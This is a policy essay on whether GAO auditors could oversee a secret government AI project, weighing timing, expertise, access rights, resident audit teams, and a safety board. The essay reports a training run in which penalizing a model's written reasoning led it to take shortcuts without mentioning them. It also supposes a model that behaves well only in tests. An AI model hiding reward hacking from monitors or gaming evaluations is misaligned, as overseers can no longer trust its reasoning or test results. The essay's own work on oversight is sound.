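Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on October 13, 2026, describes a training error that shows how hard it could be for an audit office to catch a safety failure. Many AI models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it to learn how the model reached its answer. Developers can also penalize a model during training for taking shortcuts, such as writing a program that passes a test without solving the underlying problem.

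Google reported that in one training run it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The 61% drop therefore did not mean that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

If this had happened in a state project, the settings for the training run would have shown from the start what the penalty applied to. But nobody would have labeled it as an error, and the most obvious statistic would have looked like good news, so an auditor who read only the managers' summaries might have reported a 61% improvement.

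The auditor would also have needed the model's settings and samples of its work. A national laboratory could probably hand these over, but a company that supplied the model as a service might say its contract did not require it to.

Whether the auditor understood the settings would depend partly on the project's own rules. Google gave the error as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. If the project had a written rule like that, the auditor could report the error as an ordinary finding under GAO's standards. The criterion is that reasoning should not be penalized, the condition is that one run had such a penalty, the cause is an accident in the training, and the effect is more hidden shortcuts. A technically trained auditor could establish the criterion and the condition by comparing the rule with the settings.

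The effect of penalizing a model's reasoning would be harder to prove. Someone would have to examine what the model had done, because its own account had become less reliable. If the project had no rule about penalizing reasoning, the auditor would need to know already that doing so was a bad idea.

An outside auditor would be unlikely to do all this before the project started using the model. An auditor who arrived later could still ask how long the project took to notice the penalty, whether staff had relied on the model in the meantime, and whether anyone had checked other training runs for the same mistake. Those questions would be especially valuable in a secret project. The public knows about this error because Google disclosed it, and a secret project would not publish a similar account.

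### An 18-month audit of a two-month-old model

GAO's audit of DOGE's access to government systems took 18 months. By comparison, Anthropic published *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* in September 2026 and announced a stronger model on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A developer that released a model every two months would release nine during an 18-month audit.

Public releases are only a rough guide, because a state project might release none of its models. A better measure is how much a model can change before it needs new tests. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's safety framework required new tests whenever "effective compute" doubled, while Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind for a sixfold one. Effective compute combines the processing used to train a model with improvements in the methods.

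Suppose a project's effective compute quadruples every year. During an 18-month audit, it would double three times. Under the strictest of those rules, engineers would have tested new models three times in that period, and the final audit report would probably describe a system the project no longer used.

This matters less when the fault lies in the organization. A project that ignored objections to one model may well ignore objections to the next, and engineers often reuse training code, so an error that auditors find in one model can recur in later ones. But organizations can also change quickly. GAO audited the Energy Department's Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations from December 2024 to February 2026, according to E&E News' *DOE failing to oversee $21B in clean energy projects*. Most of the office's staff left during 2025.

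Auditors can brief a committee or warn the agency as soon as they have solid evidence, without waiting for a final report, much as GAO gave Congress a fact sheet on the Navy's frigate in time for the budget. If auditors of an AI project found that nobody had run three required tests, a two-page note in the week before a decision would be more useful than a thorough report a year later.

### Would auditors add anything?

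An audit office could help because a secret project would have few outside critics, and its own safety staff would depend on it for their careers and clearances. GAO already has many cleared employees who do not work for the President. They are also used to reading large numbers of dull records over several years, so they might notice that the project had promised the same test in three successive plans and never run it.

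GAO can also examine urgent programs. In 2021 it reported on vaccine development under Operation Warp Speed, the crash program against Covid-19 that the government had started the year before.

Skeptics can reply that auditors would arrive late, would not understand the technology and could only give advice. Hastings-Woodhouse partly agrees, saying that GAO and the inspectors general could provide a useful foundation but are unlikely to have the technical expertise needed to test a project's risk management. People who know both AI and auditing are rare, and a large state project might already have hired many of the AI experts.

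The skeptics' point about expertise is mostly right for the last two failures in the table, but much weaker for the first three. An auditor can see that a safety post has been vacant for a year without understanding neural networks. The skeptics' point about lateness also depends on the failure, since a vacancy or an ignored objection can remain a problem long enough for an audit to find it.

The complaint that auditors only advise is harder to answer. Their advice on a weapon matters mainly when Congress controls the money, and Congress has some control over Genesis. According to Wilkinson, both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, and a Senate committee proposed a ceiling of about $468 million for related work. But Congress does not appropriate the $2.5 billion in help that companies have promised. A project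 that got most of its computing from companies could continue for some time after a committee had lost confidence in it.

Audits could also do harm by reassuring people too much. Suppose a model has learned to behave well only in tests, and GAO reports that the project has filled every post and completed every test. Legislators might take the report to mean that the model is safe. Auditors could reduce this risk by stating plainly that they had checked the testing procedures but had not established how the model would behave, though some legislators would probably still miss the distinction.

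Project managers would object that every extra person with access to the model makes it easier to steal. That is a good reason not to give auditors copies of the model, but not a reason to keep them from inspecting records or watching tests on the project's premises. GAO worked under similar conditions at the NSA.

### How to improve the odds

Congress could write GAO's access into the project's founding law by ordering GAO to audit the project, listing the records GAO must receive, and requiring contractors to keep and supply them. There is a precedent in the 2021 infrastructure law, which required GAO to review how the Energy Department's clean energy office evaluated proposals and awarded projects, so the auditors did not have to wait for a member of Congress to ask. The founding law could also name the committees that would receive a secret report, and allow GAO to sue for the project's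 records even if the President labels the project foreign intelligence.

This is the cheapest remedy, and the others would achieve little without it. It would not be enough on its own, because an audit can still come late. GAO published its audit of the clean energy office more than four years after that law passed. Genesis also had no founding law to put such terms in, because it began with an executive order, which committed no money. Gil says he wants Congress to make the mission "their own", and legislators could ask for audit rights in return for long-term funding.

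An audit office could station a small permanent team at the project to review test plans and staffing every week and report problems within days. This would do more than any other remedy to make audits timely. The team would also learn whom to ask, which is difficult for visiting auditors when staff cannot discuss their work freely.

Auditors who spend years in the same building may become too friendly with its managers, so GAO would need to rotate them. It would also have to pay for them. By contrast, the Energy Department's inspector general is requesting a 54% cut in its travel budget, to $1.2 million, although the department has 25 widely scattered sites.

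Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the project, like those Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank bailout. Such an office could recruit AI specialists and would not have to audit the rest of a department. GAO could also expand its own science team or borrow people from independent testing groups such as METR, which has evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

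Technical staff could read training settings, choose their own tests and look for errors like Google's. That would give the auditors some chance of finding a fault that nobody had recorded. But ten specialists would still be checking the work of hundreds or thousands of engineers, and testers who depend on AI companies for other contracts might hesitate to embarrass them. A special inspector general would also be more vulnerable than GAO, because the President can remove an inspector general but not the Comptroller General.

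The government could create a safety regulator and have the auditor check its work. The board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would judge the safety cases and could stop the project. It would be stronger than the safety board for nuclear weapons plants, which can only make recommendations, and would leave technical decisions to people who could understand them.

The audit office could then check whether the board had received every safety case and seen the staff's objections, how often it had said no, and whether the project had ever gone ahead without permission. If the board had approved 30 training runs in a row, each within a day, an auditor would have good reason to ask how carefully its members had read the evidence. This work would suit an audit office because the board's decisions would create the dated, signed records that auditors work best with.

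But the board might have no reliable way to judge the evidence either. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that a careful project would probably have to pause. Experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, so the choice of board members could decide the outcome. An administration in a hurry could appoint people who would approve almost anything, and an auditor could then truthfully report that the board had followed every procedure.
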